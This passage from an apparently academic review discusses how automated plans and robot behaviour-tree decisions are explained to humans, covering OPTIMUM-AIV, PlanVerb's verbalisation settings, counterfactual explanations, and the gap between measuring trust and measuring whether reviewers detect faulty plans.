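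OPTIMUM-AIV's designers tried to reduce the effort by reusing what people had already entered. Engineers could start from an old plan or a generic one for the type of spacecraft, and could load activities, resources and constraints from existing databases. The design also included a notepad where users could record how an activity, resource or constraint had worked out, for the next team to use. Engineers still had to describe the activities, their parts and their requirements, and Arentoft and colleagues say this work made up most of the first stage.

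Evidence from outside planning gives some reason to think that recording reasons can be worth the effort. Polyak and Tate cite an estimate that, in software projects, a mismatch between the requirements and the finished system can cost more than 100 times as much if nobody notices it early. If planning mistakes were as expensive, recorded reasons would only have to prevent a few to be worth writing. But the work of registering inferences discouraged many people from using truth maintenance systems. The accounts of OPTIMUM-AIV and the 2009 evaluation don't include how many hours people spent recording reasons, so nobody can use them to work out whether the records were worth the effort.

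### Explanations in ordinary sentences

Even a complete record is of little use to someone who can't read it. In *PlanVerb*, Canal, Krivić and colleagues tested a program that turns plans into English. It works with non-hierarchical plans and bases its explanations on the plans' causal links.

Someone who knows the domain first adds a few tags to each action and fact. For a robot's movement, the tags give the verb ("go", "travel" or "move"), the subject (the robot) and the phrases for its start and destination. The program fills in the names, conjugates the verb and joins the sentences. It can use past tense for steps the robot has completed and future tense for the rest. Canal and colleagues acknowledge that tagging takes manual work, but each tag works for every plan in that domain.

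Readers can adjust the text with four settings:

| Setting | What it changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | detail within a sentence | from coordinates and durations to only the essential details |
| Locality | which actions appear | the whole plan, a range of steps, or one object or type of action |
| Specificity | how much the program condenses | from every action to the main highlights |
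| Explanation | which reasons appear | from none to every causal link |

The program condenses a plan by merging similar steps. If a robot goes from A to B, B to C and C to D, the program can summarize this as a trip from A to D. At the most abstract setting, the text omits B and C. That helps a reader who wants to know where the robot will end up, but a safety officer who knows that C is closed for repairs could not tell from the text that the robot passes through it.

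The program distinguishes between immediate and deferred justifications. Action aⱼ is an immediate justification of an earlier action aᵢ if aᵢ and every action between the two have a causal link to aⱼ. If aᵢ has a link to aⱼ but some action in between does not, the justification is deferred. For example, if a robot unlocks a door and then goes through it, going through is an immediate justification for unlocking, and the program can put both in one sentence. If the robot picks up a parcel in between that it doesn't need for going through the door, the justification is deferred.

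The five levels of explanation add these reasons in stages. The first gives none, and the second gives only immediate justifications. The third and fourth add some deferred justifications and the goals that actions achieve, and only the fifth includes every deferred justification. A reader is most likely to wonder about a step when its purpose comes much later in the plan, so the shorter explanations tend to leave out the reasons that an auditor would find hardest to guess.

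Canal and colleagues evaluated the program in a survey with 42 participants and found that people could read the descriptions and that the explanations helped them answer questions about the plan. These answers are better evidence than a rating would have been, because people often believe they understand something when they don't.

This evidence concerns understanding, though, and a clear explanation of a faulty plan can be just as easy to understand as one of a sound plan. If the domain description wrongly lists the door as one the robot can unlock, a participant could correctly answer that the robot unlocks it in order to go through. That answer would count in favour of the explanation, even though the plan would fail because the robot could not get through the door.

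### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can produce more natural sentences than a set of tags can, and it can answer questions that nobody anticipated. But it is hard to make sure that it gives the program's actual reasons and not just plausible ones. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) discusses this problem for behaviour trees, which are widely used to control robots.

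A behaviour tree resembles a decomposition tree, but the robot runs through it repeatedly as it acts. The two main types of node are sequence nodes and fallback nodes. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and succeeds only if they all do. A fallback node also runs its children from left to right, but stops as soon as one succeeds. If a robot is using the second option under a fallback node, the first has normally failed.

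Earlier programs answered "why are you doing this?" by describing the nodes above the current one in a tree, much as an HTN planner can point to a step's parent task. Tagliamonte and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. According to Love and colleagues, the robot's software gave the model the tree, its current state and any assumptions that had proved false. The model had to infer the answer from these and put it into words.

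In this arrangement, the program computes the facts and the language model supplies the reasoning that connects them to the question. Love and colleagues object that the model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the tree's actual reasoning. They also cite a follow-up user study by LeMasurier and colleagues (2024), which found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

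Newer language models are much more capable than those of 2024, and users might well prefer their explanations. The objection about the missing guarantee still applies, however. A better model will probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to notice because its explanations will sound more convincing.

Love and colleagues have a program find the reasons instead. It saves snapshots of the tree and the robot's surroundings as the robot acts, and builds a model of which facts influence which decisions. When somebody asks "why A and not B?", the program changes facts in that model and runs the decision again until it finds changes that would have led to B. The explanation has two parts:

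⟨R, C⟩

R is the set of true statements that explain A. C is a set of pairs (J, K), where J is a change to one of the statements in R and K is what would have followed from that change. K must imply B.

In their example, a robot gives a patient a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The robot ended the exercise because the patient's frustration level was 0.8 (stated in R). If the level had been 0.7 or lower (J in C), the robot would have repeated the sequence (K in C).

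From Krarup and colleagues' comparison of two plans, the caregiver might instead learn that repeating the sequence would have taken three minutes longer, even if time had played no part in the robot's choice. Love and colleagues' program changes the circumstances and checks what the robot would have chosen, so its answer is about the cause of the choice. This method requires every part of the tree to always respond the same way to the same input, and it depends on an accurate description of what each part takes into account.

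Love and colleagues show that the program correctly explains decisions across a wide range of trees and situations. An auditor needs explanations to be correct before they are well worded, because a well-worded explanation of the wrong cause does more harm than a clumsy but correct one.

The approach would also make language models safer to use. A program could find R and C, and a language model could then turn them into a sentence suited to the caregiver. If the sentence gave the reason as "frustration and tiredness", anyone with the formal version could see that the model had added the tiredness. The earlier arrangement provides no separately computed reason to check the sentence against.

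### Liking an explanation and finding a fault

Studies of explanations often treat satisfaction, trust and understanding as if they were steps toward the same end. They can come apart, and an auditor needs something else as well:

| Outcome | What studies with people found |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Minecraft players gave higher ratings to instructions that taught them the name of a part before using it |
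| Trust | People trusted a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less than template-based ones |
| Understanding | PlanVerb's explanations helped people answer questions about a plan |
| Detection of faulty plans | No result |

None of these studies reports how many faulty plans people caught with and without an explanation. The Minecraft experiment tested instructions for carrying out a plan, and its players had no reason to look for mistakes in the plan. Krarup and colleagues' collection of questions shows what people want to know about plans, but not how they use the answers.

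Trust is a particularly poor substitute for measuring how well people check plans. Bercher and colleagues name greater trust as one purpose of the explanations in their home-theatre assistant, especially when something has gone wrong and the assistant presents a new plan. Greater trust makes sense as a goal only if the new plan is good. Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject 20 plans, four of which are faulty. Explanations that persuade the reviewer to approve all 20 would maximize trust but let every faulty plan through. Useful explanations would make the reviewer more willing to approve the 16 sound plans and less willing to approve the four faulty ones.

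Model reconciliation carries the same risk. In the landslide example from the previous section, the coordinator might give in and accept that the road is open. A study that measured agreement with the planner would count this as a success.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant faults in some plans, then give one group only the lists of actions and another group the same lists with their recorded reasons. They would record how many faults each group found, how many sound plans it wrongly rejected, and how long it took. Time matters because an auditor with a fixed number of hours might find more faults by reading twice as many plans without explanations.

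The results would also depend on which kinds of fault the researchers planted. Causal links should make it easy to find a step that no longer serves any purpose, but they might not help people find a wrong travel time. If the researchers planted only faults that the links make easier to find, they would overstate how useful the records are.

After the 2009 evaluation, the researchers on the Collaborative Planning Model proposed experiments on the benefits and drawbacks of recording reasons. They suggested measuring, among other things, how much work the recording took, how useful the reasons were to planners in different places, and how well other planners understood them. They did not suggest counting the mistakes that planners found in each other's plans.
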